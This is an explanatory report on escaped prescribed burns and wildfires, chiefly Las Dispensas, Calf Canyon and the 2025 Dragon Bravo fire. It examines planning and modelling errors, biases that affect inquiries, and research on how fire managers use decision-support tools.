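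The effects of the two mistakes also multiply. If the fire is spreading through grass at 114 chains per hour, the same rough doubling gives 228 chains per hour, ten times the figure in the plan. Running CONTAIN with the planner's original fuel models would therefore have corrected only a small part of the shortfall. CONTAIN also models only a single escaped fire, and the crew faced about a dozen on the day of the burn.

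### How the number got through

The plan set a minimum of 18 people for this kind of burn. The complexity analysis, the document in which planners rate a burn's difficulty, justified that minimum partly by citing CONTAIN runs for fuel models 8 to 11. The review team found that nobody had made those runs. It also found that the 18 included engine crews, although engines could not reach all of Unit 10 by road. On the day of the burn, those crews had to work as hand crews.

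The technical reviewer signed six days after the planner did, praised a few parts of the plan and asked for no changes. The modelling appendix contained no CONTAIN results, and the reviewer did not notice. Missing results are harder to spot than a wrong number, and agency policy didn't require CONTAIN, so a reviewer who compared the plan with the rules would have found nothing wrong. To catch the problem, someone had to look up the runs that the complexity analysis cited.

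The error then helped to lower the burn's risk ratings. At first the planner rated safety, the difficulty of controlling an escape, and logistics as high risk. After the plan was complete, all three ratings fell to moderate. The safety rating fell because the burn needed only 18 people. The control rating fell partly because BehavePlus indicated that the crew could handle spot fires, which are new fires that embers start outside the line, and partly because workers would clear heavy fuel from around the line. That clearing later left the debris inside the unit. The review team could find no new measure that justified lowering the logistics rating.

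Because every element was rated moderate, the burn as a whole was rated moderate too. A high rating would have called for a more senior burn boss, and perhaps a more cautious administrator. In the analysis the administrator saw, the risks seemed to have fallen, but according to the review team they had not.

More than two years later, the number 18 was still influencing decisions. A crew of 14 cancelled just before the burn, leaving 31 people on site. In an account that the U.S. Forest Service (2022) released with the burn's records, a staff member explained that this was still enough, at "almost double the required numbers". Having 31 people gave a sensible margin over 18, but if the number needed rises in proportion to the rate of line building, 48 chains per hour would have required about 38 people, and the grass would have required many more. The staff probably felt cautious because their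 crew was well above the minimum they were using.

### The day of the burn

Snow fell the weekend before the burn, and the paperwork cited it as offsetting the long drought. Samples from 3 April seemed to support this. Dead wood held 11 to 16 percent moisture, and the staff account describes the fuel as well within prescription. But the same samples showed that the living needles were drying out. Needle moisture in the four conifers sampled had fallen by an average of 19 percentage points since mid-March, to 94 percent. Analysts without measurements usually assume 100 percent when they model whether fire will climb into the treetops. The plan required staff to measure needle moisture but set no limit for it, so they had no threshold for judging this worrying reading.

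Weather information was poor as well. The automatic weather station that best represented the site, Bartley, was out of service because nobody had maintained it. The Pecos station was working, but it stands on the far side of a major ridge, and the review team judged it unrepresentative. The crew relied on site forecasts and a handheld weather meter.

Before ignition, that morning's forecast gave a minimum humidity of 9 to 13 percent, and most of that range was below the prescription's minimum of 12 percent.

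The crew lit the test fire at 11:34 on a rocky knob with thin, patchy fuel. The plan required a spot that was easy to control and representative of the whole unit. The crew chose the knob because it was easy to control, but it was not representative, because the main burn then moved downhill into the contractors' debris. Even on the knob, individual trees went up in flames wherever heavy fuel lay beneath them. The burn boss judged the test successful and told the dispatcher so at 12:34.

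The lookout recorded the weather every hour. The review team later recalculated the humidity from the lookout's own temperature readings, using standard tables:

| Time | Humidity in the log | Humidity recalculated | Probability of ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 12:00 | 25% | 24% | 50% |
| 13:00 | 22% | 11% | 60% |
| 14:00 | 23% | 23% | 60% |
| 15:00 | 18% | 13% | 70% |
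| 16:00 | 10% | 6% | 70% |

Probability of ignition is the chance that an ember landing on fuel will start a fire. The complexity analysis had listed it as low outside the unit in one place and as moderate to high in another. By mid-afternoon the probability was 70 percent.

The first spot fire appeared at 13:35, and the crew put it out at once. A second, at 14:26, grew to a quarter of an acre before they stopped it. The crew on that side paused ignition until 15:45. Ten minutes later there were several spot fires, and all ignition stopped. At 16:06 the burn boss reported about a dozen and asked for the contingency crews, the backup the plan relied on. They were at a training event in Taos, about 70 miles away according to the 100 Fires Project's *Hermits Peak/Calf Canyon Fire* (2023). At 16:30 the fire ran uphill through the treetops. The burn boss recommended declaring a wildfire, and the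 administrator did so at about 16:38, four hours after the dispatcher heard that the test fire was a success.

### Did the crew follow the plan?

In the foreword to the review, U.S. Forest Service chief Randy Moore wrote that the employees "followed all procedures and policies". The review team also found that staff had followed the approved plan, and it marked every required element of the plan as consistent with policy. But one of the team's tables shows that conditions went outside the limits for the burn. Humidity fell to 10 percent, below the minimum of 12, and fine dead fuel dried to 4 percent moisture, below the minimum of 5. The crew also lit the test fire in the wrong kind of place. The plan told them to check the weather every half hour once humidity came close to 12 percent, and there is no record that they did.

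The timing explains some of this. The lookout's log first shows humidity below the limit at 16:00, five minutes after the crew had stopped lighting, so by its own records the crew was within the limit the whole time it was adding fire. The recalculated figures are less favorable, with humidity at 11 percent at 13:00, when a second team was just starting to light its side. But they jump back to 23 percent an hour later, so the 13:00 temperatures may be wrong. The review team describes the logged humidity as nearly 10 percent too high, yet in its table the gap is 11 points at one reading and zero at two others. Nobody can trace the cause of the discrepancy because the crew didn't record dew points, even though the plan required it.

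"Followed the plan" fairly describes what the crew believed and intended, but not what they did, given the test fire and the missing weather checks. It also distracts from the bigger problem that a crew could have followed this plan exactly and still had too few people. The policy checks covered whether each element was present and in the proper form. The fuel description passed, with a note beside it that its fuel models were inaccurate and had contributed to the escape.

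### What went wrong, and whose error it was

BehavePlus seems to have worked correctly. It was given fuel model 10 and produced a reasonable rate of spread for that model. People chose the fuel models, and a person treated the fire's speed as the speed the crew needed. A more accurate spread equation would not have prevented either mistake.

People still relied too heavily on the model in how they used its result. The assumptions behind the minimum of 18 people were lost as the figure passed from the model to the complexity analysis, then to the administrator and finally to the staff discussing a cancelled crew. By then it was simply "the required numbers". More oddly, the plan referred to CONTAIN runs that nobody had made, which gave it the authority of a model that had not been run.

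The clearest overreliance that day was on the wind forecast. Staff chose Unit 10 partly because the forecast was for a northwest wind, which would push the fire away from the wilderness and private land. People on the burn told the review team that forecasts seldom matched what happened in that terrain. At 11:00, before the test fire, the wind was already from the southwest, and according to the staff account, smoke drifted on southwest winds for most of the day. The team called this "an over-reliance on predicted winds". The crew could have caught this error, unlike the staffing error, by observing the wind. They had the local knowledge to doubt the forecast and could see that it was wrong, but they went ahead with the burn.

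Other failures occurred because nobody sought better advice, even though CONTAIN was part of the program that the planner already had open. Mapping tools such as FlamMap could have predicted fire behaviour across the real terrain, including outside the unit, where the plan paid too little attention to the fuel. The review team recommended making such modelling compulsory, and noted that few people have the skills to do it well and that their number is shrinking. The modelling would have helped with the grass, which was on the 2014 map. That map could not show debris from 2021, so someone had to walk the line to check for it. People did, and on 5 April a firing boss and four members of the visiting crew discussed whether the debris might be too dense, but nobody reran the calculations.

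Schedule pressure is the hardest of these to weigh. A government shutdown, a court injunction over the Mexican spotted owl and the pandemic had held up work for years, and the review team found that the forest, the district and the burn boss all expected to start catching up. District fire staff felt pressure to "accomplish the mission". Some people on the burn thought the conditions were risky but accepted the assignment. But the district was not willing to burn at any cost. It had called off the burn several times that spring because of wind, snow or wet roads, most recently two days before the burn went ahead.

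Pressure could explain why the crew burned during a brief gap in the weather while their backup was away at a training event. It is a weaker explanation for the 22.8 figure, which the planner wrote down in 2019, when no ignition date was close and the owl injunction was blocking the work. An agency that relieved the pressure but kept its planning methods could expect the same error again.

Correcting any one of these failures might not have saved the burn. Thirty-eight people might not have caught a dozen spot fires either, and hindsight makes missed warnings look more decisive than they were. A test fire in the debris probably had the best chance of helping, because it would have shown the crew what the model had left out while the fire was still small.

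### Calf Canyon, where the result took three months

In January 2022, three months before Las Dispensas, the same district burned piles of thinning debris in Gallinas Canyon. InciWeb's *Gallinas Canyon WUI Prescribed Pile Burn* (2022) gives 11 January as the second day of the work. The U.S. Forest Service's *District Wide Pile Burn Plan* (2021) rated the complexity as low and required only three people. Apart from smoke rules, the plan's only condition was that continuous snow cover the whole unit until staff declared the fire out.

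At Calf Canyon, the safeguard was snow rather than a computer's prediction. The Rothermel equation describes a flaming front and can't predict how long heat will smoulder under a pile. Calf Canyon is therefore poor evidence about reliance on models, but it illustrates delayed feedback very well.

The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas Canyon Pile Prescribed Burn Declared Wildfire Review 2022* describes the snow cover during ignition as varying, so it is unclear whether the burn met its one condition even at the start. Heat survived in the piles through the winter. According to the 100 Fires Project, aircraft with heat sensors detected it on 8 April, and crews went to secure a 1.5-acre hotspot the next day. They worked on it and monitored it for several days while the flights continued. By 18 April the flights were detecting no heat.

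The Santa Fe National Forest said in a statement quoted by Wildfire Today that the fire reignited and escaped on 19 April, 98 days after that second day of burning. By 21 April it covered 220 acres. On 22 April, in gusts of up to 67 miles per hour, it merged with the Hermits Peak Fire, and the combined fire spread 11 miles northwest.

On 18 April, anyone assessing the pile burn would have counted it as a success. It was three months old, the crews had secured the one hotspot, and the latest flights had found no hotspots.

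Moore wrote that a pile burn smouldering for months and then escaping had been "nearly unheard of until recently", but the district had seen something similar. The U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2018) describes how the district lit piles in the same watershed in the autumn of 2017, with light snow on the ground. Little more snow came, what fell melted quickly, and fire crept away from the piles for weeks. Managers declared part of it a wildfire in January 2018. Unlike the Las Dispensas fire, it stayed inside the project area and was never hidden under a winter's snow. But it showed that snow in this district might melt before a fire went out, and the 2021 plan still depended on snow.

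### What the combined fire cost

The combined fire burned 341,471 acres. Wildfire Today's *US Forest Service to resume prescribed fires* reports that 903 structures burned, somewhat fewer than the combined count of homes and other buildings given earlier. Nobody can say how much of the damage the Las Dispensas burn would have caused alone, so it would be wrong to blame the modelling error for all of it.

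In 2022 Congress passed the Hermit's Peak/Calf Canyon Fire Assistance Act to compensate people for their losses, and by the end of that year it had set aside $3.95 billion. That sum doesn't measure the damage, but it gives a sense of scale. If an ordinary burn is worth $100,000, the illustrative figure used earlier, it would take 39,500 successful burns to make up for this fire, or nearly nine years of burning at the Forest Service's usual rate.

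The losses continued after the fire was out. The fire had damaged the soil across more than half of the burned area, so rain ran straight off it. The newsletter *Wildfire Wednesdays #141* reports that the resulting floods killed at least three people and washed ash and debris into the water supply of Las Vegas, which the burn was supposed to protect. The National Weather Service received more than 75 preliminary reports of flash floods and debris flows there between June 2022 and June 2024. Officials were still planning how to restore road access to Gallinas Canyon in 2026, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Hermit's Peak Calf Canyon Recovery*.

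## Other fire inquiries, and what inquiries can prove

At Las Dispensas, people relied too heavily on a wind forecast and a staffing figure, whereas federal reviewers faulted managers of a 2025 fire at the Grand Canyon for making too little use of forecasts and predictive tools. Lightning, not an escaped burn, started this fire on 4 July on the canyon's remote North Rim, and the park chose to hold it within boundaries. Between 11 and 13 July it destroyed the historic Grand Canyon Lodge and dozens of other buildings. The official account is the Department of the Interior's *2025 Dragon Bravo Fire Significant Wildland Fire Review* (2026), dated August 2026 and released in November.

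### Three approvals of one strategy

On 6 July the park superintendent, who was also the agency administrator for the fire, recorded a "confine and contain" strategy in WFDSS. Under this strategy, crews use natural or built barriers to keep a fire inside a chosen area. WFDSS decisions on 9 and 11 July kept the strategy, and the reviewers found no record that anyone had reassessed whether it could still work.

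Over those days, officials evacuated visitors from the North Rim because of a second fire nearby, White Sage. Dragon Bravo also went past its planned barriers, crossed a road that crews had designated as a control line, and started spot fires.

The reviewers also found that the WFDSS planning area did not fully include the North Rim's developed area, where the lodge stood, and that the decisions did not explicitly name it as a priority to protect. If the boundary is in the wrong place, the approver can see a list of things to protect that leaves out some buildings. The park already had the missing information. Its 2025 fire management plan ruled out managing fires for their ecological benefits in that area and classed the lodge and surrounding cabins among more than 370 high-risk structures, according to ABC15's *NPS defends the handling of 'Dragon Bravo' Fire that destroyed historic Grand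 Canyon Lodge*.

On 11 July, staff completed a risk and complexity assessment, a form whose ratings indicate how large a team a fire needs. The Department of the Interior reviewers thought its indicators suggested that the fire had exceeded local capacity, but the park kept managing it as a Type 3 incident, the level below a complex incident management team, until early on 14 July. This is the closest example in the account of people having sound advice and not following it. But staff completed the form on the day the fire broke out, and a larger team takes time to assemble, so ordering one immediately might not have saved the lodge.

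In *Federal review faults leadership failures in Grand Canyon fire that destroyed lodge*, Montoya Bryan (2026) describes a communication breakdown that delayed the use of fire retardant by several days. Officials decided to use it only after the lodge and several other structures had burned.

### Would better use of the tools have helped?

One of the review's seven themes is that "critical information and predictive tools were not readily used to make informed decisions". This theme takes up about three pages, compared with nine on who had the authority and expertise to decide. According to Focal News in *Interior Department report faults leadership and planning, not drought* (2026), the reviewers found that forecasts and signs of fire growth were available, but officials did not use them to set clear thresholds for reconsidering the strategy. The reviewers recommended that fire leaders regularly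 re-evaluate their strategies against the weather, the fire's behaviour and the resources available.

Managers had tools for this. NWCG's (2025) guide to analytical support for the 2025 season recommends that crews load several mobile applications before the season and get used to them. One is WindNinja, which predicts how wind will flow over complex terrain.

Within days of the fire, the Park Service had told the Associated Press that containment lines were in place and crews were ready when the wind shifted suddenly and far exceeded the forecast. A fire information officer said gusts had topped 40 miles per hour at night, when fires normally calm down. Independent reporting supports the agency's account of the forecast. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How a 'good fire' in the Grand Canyon exploded into a raging inferno* found that the official forecasts predicted only light winds before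 the fire jumped its lines.

If so, paying closer attention to the wind forecast would have reassured managers. The review's criticism about thresholds is stronger, because an agency can decide in advance to reconsider its strategy if the fire crosses a certain road, whatever the forecast. FSPro might also have helped. Its simulations can include winds that nobody expects that week, so they could have shown some chance of the fire reaching the lodge, though the superintendent might still have accepted a small chance.

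The forecast also can't explain the planning area, which depended on where the buildings stood. The other half of the Park Service's defence was that the fire had been "under a full suppression strategy from the outset", but the agency's WFDSS decisions and its social media posts the week before described a confine and contain strategy. The claim could be spin or honest confusion. The reviewers found that staff disagreed about what the terms for fire strategies meant.

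Two Arizona Republic reporters made a different case against the park in an interview for KNAU's *Arizona Republic report alleges mismanagement of Dragon Bravo Fire* (2025). The park's fire plan listed four critical thresholds: temperature above 70°F, humidity below 15 percent, wind above 10 miles per hour and gusts above 15. On 10 July, the day before the fire escaped, the weather crossed three thresholds, and the wind was 2 miles per hour short of the fourth. One of the reporters, Stephanie Murray, compared this to three of four red warning lights being on.

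The three lights may be weaker evidence than they look, because July afternoons on the North Rim usually reach the upper seventies, which would keep the temperature light on for most of the month. How alarming they are depends on how many other July days had three lights in years when nothing burned down. Anyone with the weather station's records could count those days.

The fire historian Stephen Pyne, who spent 15 years on a Grand Canyon fire crew, had a better argument based on how often past fires had grown large. He told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that every large fire in the region happens in the hot, dry weeks before the summer monsoon, and the monsoon was already late. He acknowledged that officials might have had information outsiders lacked, but thought "the odds were really against them."

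### Who changed the report

According to Firehouse's *Report Changes Criticized by Two on Team Probing Grand Canyon Wildfire* (2026), two of the review team's experts agree with the published report's recommendations but have complained that it contains unattributed changes. If they are right, readers can't be sure which passages express the team's judgement.

The Interior Department also had a stake in the conclusions. Its deputy secretary ordered the review of one of its own bureaus while the department was moving fire staff out of those bureaus and into the new U.S. Wildland Fire Service. When the report came out, that service told Montoya Bryan that what mattered was recognising "the need for a unified and aggressive approach". The department had already switched to full suppression by April 2026, when Burgum described the change to a congressional subcommittee, four months before the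 date on the finished review. Axios Phoenix links the switch to the Dragon Bravo Fire.

The review could still be right despite the complaint. The dates of the WFDSS decisions and the boundary of the planning area are matters of record, and an editor could hardly change them unnoticed. The complaint matters more for the review's broad judgements, such as the statement that "the most consequential drivers were not environmental".

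### Four earlier escapes

Inquiries into escaped burns have found similar lapses for at least 25 years. In May 2000, National Park Service staff in New Mexico lit the burn that became the Cerro Grande Fire and destroyed more than 200 homes in Los Alamos. Federal investigators found that staff hadn't used the correct process for rating the burn's complexity, that nobody had substantively reviewed the plan before officials approved it, and that planners hadn't evaluated conditions just outside the boundary. Planners and reviewers made closely related mistakes about two decades later at Las Dispensas, also in New Mexico.

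At Margaret River in Western Australia, a state agency lit coastal heath in early September 2011. The burn escaped about eleven weeks later, on 23 November, and destroyed more than 30 homes. Mick Keelty, a former head of the Australian Federal Police, led the inquiry, which focused on how the agency had assessed and managed the risk. No weather forecast from early September could have covered late November, so the agency needed to keep reassessing the burn until it was out.

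The Colorado State Forest Service lit the Lower North Fork burn, southwest of Denver, on 22 March 2012. Much of the fuel was shredded wood left by thinning machines, which standard fuel models represented poorly. The plan required daily patrols afterwards, but nobody patrolled on 25 March, though forecasters were warning of high winds the next day. The winds blew embers out of the unit on 26 March, and the fire killed three people. When residents phoned to report smoke, dispatchers told some of them that it was a controlled burn. Because there had been a controlled burn there four days earlier, the residents' correct warnings sounded like false alarms.

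In Victoria, Australia, the state environment department lit a burn near Lancefield on 30 September 2015, when unusually hot weather was forecast for the following days. The fire crossed its control lines on 3 October and broke out again on 6 October, burning more than 3,000 hectares, including land in the Cobaw area, and destroying several houses. An independent investigation led by Murray Carter, a fire official from Western Australia, found that the department had not planned or staffed the burn adequately.

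| Fire | What the advice said | What people did with it | Time until the failure showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerro Grande, 2000 | A complexity rating, reached by the wrong process | Approved the plan without a substantive review | 1 day to a declared wildfire, 6 to the loss of homes |
| Margaret River, 2011 | A risk assessment that supported burning | Lit the burn, which was still alive in late November | About 11 weeks |
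| Lower North Fork, 2012 | Conditions suitable on the day, then a warning of high winds | Burned, then missed a patrol the day before the winds | 4 days |
| Lancefield-Cobaw, 2015 | Hot weather expected within days | Went ahead with too few staff for the risk | 3 days to the first breach, 6 to the main escape |
| Dragon Bravo, 2025 | Light winds, then an assessment suggesting that the fire had exceeded local capacity | Kept the strategy, and kept a Type 3 organisation until 14 July | 5 days from the first WFDSS decision |

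The trouble in these cases was usually in a rating or a judgement, and a faulty spread equation does not seem to have been the main problem in any of them. In most of the cases, conditions changed after people had made the decision. An agency could reasonably respond by requiring someone to recheck every fire each day. But before concluding that missed rechecks cause disasters, it would need to know how often people miss them and no disaster follows.

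### How knowing the ending changes the verdict

After the lodge burned, Arizona's governor demanded an investigation to learn "what warnings were ignored" (Office of Governor Katie Hobbs, *Governor Katie Hobbs Renews Calls For Investigation*, 2025). Her demand makes sense only if there were warnings that people could have recognised at the time. The Wildland Fire Service later gave the usual answer, that hindsight is "always clearer than real-time decision making", and psychologists have tested how much clearer it is.

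In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He didn't tell one group how the war had ended. He told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened. On average, people who weren't told the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34 percent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. The same thing happened with the other endings, including the false ones, so people weren't just recalling history. Being told an ending also changed which facts in the account people considered relevant.

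This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been more predictable than it was. People find it hard to correct for. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, and their answers still leaned towards that outcome. A reviewer who sincerely tries to ignore the fire faces the same difficulty.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied a related mistake in 1988. In one of their cases, a surgeon decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Success would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of such patients died from the operation. Some participants read that the man recovered, and others that he died. Both groups were told the same odds, which the surgeon also knew, yet participants rated the decision as worse when the man died. This is outcome bias,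 which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. It differs from hindsight bias because participants were told the odds and didn't have to estimate them.

Experts do this too. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case came in two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Reviewers were about 30 percentage points less likely to call the care appropriate when the injury was permanent. Their job was much like a fire review team's, except that they worked from short written cases and couldn't interview anyone.

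Some of the Dragon Bravo findings are more exposed to these biases than others. The reviewers wrote that the repeated approvals "did not reflect awareness of changing conditions or escalating risk". On 10 July the fire covered about 120 acres, and the park was telling the public that it posed no threat to the developed area. Knowing what happened to the lodge tends to change how people judge whether the risk was visibly escalating by then. The finding that part of the planning area was missing is much less exposed, because anyone could have compared the map with the fire plan on 6 July.

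The same biases make decisions look better when nothing goes wrong. In the week after the lodge burned, ABC15 reported that some experts considered the Grand Canyon's fire programme exemplary because its managers had used fire successfully for years. The managers may have been more careful in those years, or they may have reapproved strategies without rechecking them and been lucky.

### The fires that nobody investigated

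Agencies rarely send a review team to a fire that went well, so inquiries show what share of disasters involved a given lapse. An agency deciding what to fix needs to know how much that lapse raises the chance of disaster. To work that out, it also needs the share of uneventful fires that involved the same lapse.

Epidemiologists faced this problem with smoking. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported on 649 men with lung cancer in British hospitals, of whom 647 smoked. That proves very little alone, because nearly all British men smoked. They also questioned 649 male patients without lung cancer, and 622 of them smoked. The useful number is the odds ratio:

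odds ratio = (smokers ÷ non-smokers among the cases) ÷ (smokers ÷ non-smokers among the comparison group)

(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14

When an outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. Smokers therefore had roughly fourteen times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, even though 99.7 percent and 95.8 percent look similar.

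Suppose, for illustration, that inquiries found managers had re-approved the strategy without reassessing it in 90 percent of wildfire disasters, which is odds of 9 to 1. If managers also skipped the reassessment on 80 percent of fires that ended well, the odds there are 4 to 1 and the odds ratio is only 2.25. If they skipped it on just 5 percent of those fires, the odds ratio is 171. The inquiries' findings would be the same in both cases, but in the second the agency should treat a skipped reassessment as an emergency.

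A comparison like this, called a case-control study, needs far fewer burns than the 14,700 per tool calculated earlier for a trial of two planning tools. A researcher could match each of the 43 escapes that GAO counted from 2012 to 2021 with four uneventful burns from the same region and season, and compare the plans for all 215 burns. If a planning error appeared in 60 percent of the plans for escaped burns and 30 percent of the others, the difference would be more than three times its standard error. Luck would then be an unlikely explanation, but some other difference between the two groups of burns could still account for the result.

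Reviewers in the study should see only documents written before ignition, with nothing to indicate how the burn ended, so that hindsight can't affect their ratings. The study would also have to exclude investigators' interviews, because investigators don't interview the crews of uneventful burns. The comparison burns would have to come from the same agencies' files as the escapes, to avoid the mismatched sources that Li and colleagues warned about in California.

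For wildfires, WFDSS already keeps a permanent record of published decisions. Reading thousands of them by hand would be slow, but Epstein and Seielstad, in *Learning from Wildfire Decision Support*, trained a language model to find mentions of 13 kinds of barrier to fire spread, such as old burn scars, in WFDSS text from 6,630 large US wildfires between 2011 and 2023. A similar model could probably pick out strategies that managers approved again without new reasoning, and a researcher could then check how those fires ended. The sample would also have to include fires that stayed small, since many of the successes are among them.

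### What one case can establish

Defenders of inquiries can fairly reply that no odds ratio would have revealed that the Las Dispensas plan cited computer runs nobody had made. A researcher comparing plans can count only the errors that someone has thought to look for, and a team found this one only by reading one file closely. Statistics on escapes also can't show how the assumptions behind a number get dropped as it passes from a model to a plan and then to a crew, or how a dispatcher comes to tell a frightened caller that the fire is under control.

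A single case can also disprove the claim that a safeguard always works. Las Dispensas showed that technical review doesn't always catch missing calculations, even if it had improved many other plans. Some errors also don't depend on the outcome. The line-building figure in that plan would have been just as wrong if the burn had gone perfectly.

But a determined team can find lapses in almost any large operation, and a series of lapses that ends in disaster will look like a cause. One test is whether someone who had only the file from the day before, and didn't know the outcome, could have pointed to the error. The missing computer runs pass this test, as do the gap in the Dragon Bravo planning area and the skipped patrol at Lower North Fork, at least by that evening. The finding "did not reflect awareness of escalating risk" passes only if someone had written down beforehand what would count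 as escalation.

How much more evidence an agency needs then depends on how burdensome or risky the remedy is. Checking that a planning area includes the nearest buildings takes minutes, so one bad fire is reason enough to require it. Putting out every fire exposes crews to danger on fires that might have threatened little, and it leaves fuel in place for later ones. To justify that policy from the record, officials would need to know how the other confined fires turned out. But Scott Stephens, a fire scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AZPM for *Grand Canyon blaze shows how managing a fire can go suddenly sideways* (2025) that people pay almost no attention to "the 99% plus that do great work". Even Dragon Bravo offers some evidence against putting out every fire. Andi Thode, a fire ecologist at Northern Arizona University, noted that it became significantly less active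 when it reached ground that had burned before.

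## Studies of decision-support tools in use by fire managers

Inquiries cover fires that ended badly, but social scientists have also asked managers how they use the tools on ordinary fires. Managers commonly say that people fill in WFDSS after they have decided what to do.

### Deciding first, documenting later

Noble (2019) interviewed 42 Forest Service employees, mostly in Oregon and Washington, for *Exploring Adoption Success of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System*. Noble drew names at random from each class of the system's users, from dispatchers to fire-behaviour specialists, and added people who had taken an advanced course in its fire models. Noble and Travis Paveglio published the results in 2020 as *Wildland Fire Decision Support System*.

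The interviewees liked having an official record they could use to explain a decision to anyone who questioned it later. But they had usually worked out a plan by talking with other managers before they opened the software, and completing the WFDSS process seldom changed it much. One said, "we use it to just basically document the decision we've already come to".

The designers of WFDSS intended managers to assess the risks, compare courses of action and then choose. When managers choose first, the analysis has no influence on the choice, so the result is neither overreliance nor underreliance. Someone reading the file, for Dragon Bravo or any other fire, can't tell which came first, because the risk assessment, course of action and rationale agree with one another either way.

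Filling in WFDSS late can still help. One of Noble's interviewees described finding something at risk that nobody had thought of, and said this could change the strategy. But some records are too vague to check anything against. In a 2014 review cited by Noble, the office that runs WFDSS found that most objectives in published decisions were written "generally enough that they could apply to any fire in the country".

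The recorded decision may also differ from what crews do. Noble's interviewees said administrators sometimes left the decision out of their instructions to an incoming team, and some teams disregarded it. In other cases the wind shifted, or political pressure pushed managers towards a different course.

*Use of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS) for full suppression* (Fillmore and Paveglio, 2023) reports a similar study in the Forest Service's Southwestern Region, which covers Arizona, New Mexico and parts of Texas and Oklahoma. The researchers interviewed 46 people between February and July 2020, again sampling at random within each class of user. The interviewees also used WFDSS mainly to share information and document decisions.

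Experienced managers in the Southwest were also open about "gaming" the software so that its output matched their own judgement. Managers departed from its risk ratings and recommended team size especially when a fire was on the borderline between two levels. On the current form, one different rating can change the recommendation. If the software's original recommendation was right, a manager who adjusts the ratings to avoid it is underrelying on the advice. But the file will show that the manager followed the recommendation, with no override to explain.

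The Southwestern managers found WFDSS more useful on fires they meant to let burn for a while to benefit the land. They had time to map possible control lines, consult biologists and archaeologists, and talk to ranchers about their fences. On fires they were trying to put out, the strategy was usually simple and they saw less point in the analysis. Federal officials now presume full suppression, so fires that managers let burn for the land's benefit should become rarer.

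### Too little time and too few analysts

Noble's interviewees blamed the late paperwork largely on a lack of time. A fire can spread all afternoon while staff prepare the decision, and arranging evacuations or briefing an incoming team is more urgent. Some of Fillmore and Paveglio's interviewees recommended publishing first and refining later, and one administrator thought a unit that took more than two hours was doing something wrong.

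Rapp, Rabung and colleagues (2020), in *Wildfire decision support tools*, interviewed 27 fire managers and weather specialists, including some from state agencies and the National Weather Service, and found similar problems across the country. In the project's final report, *Fire modeling and social science analysis of fire managers’ use of fire*, Toman, Wilson and colleagues (2021) add that WFDSS output often came too late to help early in a fire. The quality of the output also depended on whether the local unit had kept its data up to date, which understaffed units couldn't always manage. One interviewee said staff might update the fuel layers only every few years.

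Under time pressure, managers mostly fall back on experience. This is underreliance only if the analysis would have pointed to a better choice, and experienced people often don't need the analysis for a simple fire. Haste could also cause overreliance if somebody accepts a prediction made with an old fuel map without time to check it. The interviewees said much less about this second risk.

The models did influence some decisions, though often not the ones their designers intended. Rapp and colleagues found that teams used weather and fire-behaviour models to communicate and to plan tactics, as well as to set broad strategy, the use researchers usually describe. They concluded that managers may use the models, but that the models "do not dictate decisions". How teams used the models depended heavily on technical specialists, who drew on their expertise and their relationships with the team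 to compensate for unreliable output and to get useful output considered.

People who can operate WFDSS well are scarce. Fillmore and Paveglio's interviewees called them "drivers" and often knew them by name. One said that a large and complicated forest had maybe two. Noble's interviewees said that the skills fade without regular use, and that many of the best users are fire staff who are busy fighting the fire. Archaeologists and other specialists often have suitable mapping and database skills but may not be available at weekends.

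According to Fillmore and Paveglio, drivers, the people who operate the software, don't usually take part in the decision. The person most likely to notice an outdated vegetation layer may therefore have no say in the strategy, and the administrator who approves the strategy may not know that the layer exists. Without a capable analyst, the administrator may ignore sound output (underreliance) or accept wrong output unexamined (overreliance). An analyst who can explain a model's weak points on a particular fire protects against both errors.

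### From visiting experts to an online dashboard

The Forest Service tried to supply that kind of help through Risk Management Assistance (RMA), which it created in 2016 after staff discussions about firefighters taking unnecessary risks. In 2017 and 2018, teams of experienced administrators, incident managers and analysts travelled to large fires to advise the official in charge. The programme went fully remote in 2019, and the agency built a free public dashboard in 2020. RMA assisted on 11 fires in 2017 and 66 in 2020.

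The dashboard's maps address practical questions:

| Product | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Suppression difficulty index | Where crews can work more safely and easily, given the terrain, access and expected fire behaviour |
| Potential control locations | Places likely to stop a fire, from a machine-learning model of where crews contained past fires |
| Snag hazard | Where standing dead trees threaten crews |
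| Ground evacuation time | Hours needed to get from a given point to a hospital |
| Potential operational delineations | Blocks of land bounded by roads, ridges or rivers, which local staff and partners map before the fire season |
| Season-ending analysis | When the fire season has typically ended in the area |

*A Qualitative Study on the US Forest Service's Risk Management Assistance Efforts* (Schultz, Miller and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with line officers, the Forest Service officials who act as agency administrators on fires. The researchers contacted every line officer who had received Risk Management Assistance (RMA) in 2017 or 2018. Sixteen gave interviews in the summer of 2019, representing about half of the 27 fires that RMA teams had visited.

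Most of the 16 said RMA supplied evidence for their decisions, but they did not say it had changed any. They valued the structured discussion of what was at risk, and about half also valued the chance to talk openly with local partners. One officer invited county commissioners, tribal representatives and industry leaders to watch the presentations and thought this had made them less mistrustful.

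The same officer called the visit "an insurance policy that you're making good decisions", because officials in Washington ask questions when a fire costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Others were less happy because some teams arrived after the officer had published a WFDSS decision, when it was hard to change course. A few officers felt second-guessed.

Several officers said that RMA had made them more confident. *Wildfire decision support tools* (Rapp, Courtney and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how fire managers use such software, warns that greater confidence may be unrelated to better decisions and shouldn't be used to judge a tool. An officer who feels more confident after seeing a map that supports the plan may have a good plan, but if the plan is bad, the officer may now be harder to talk out of it.

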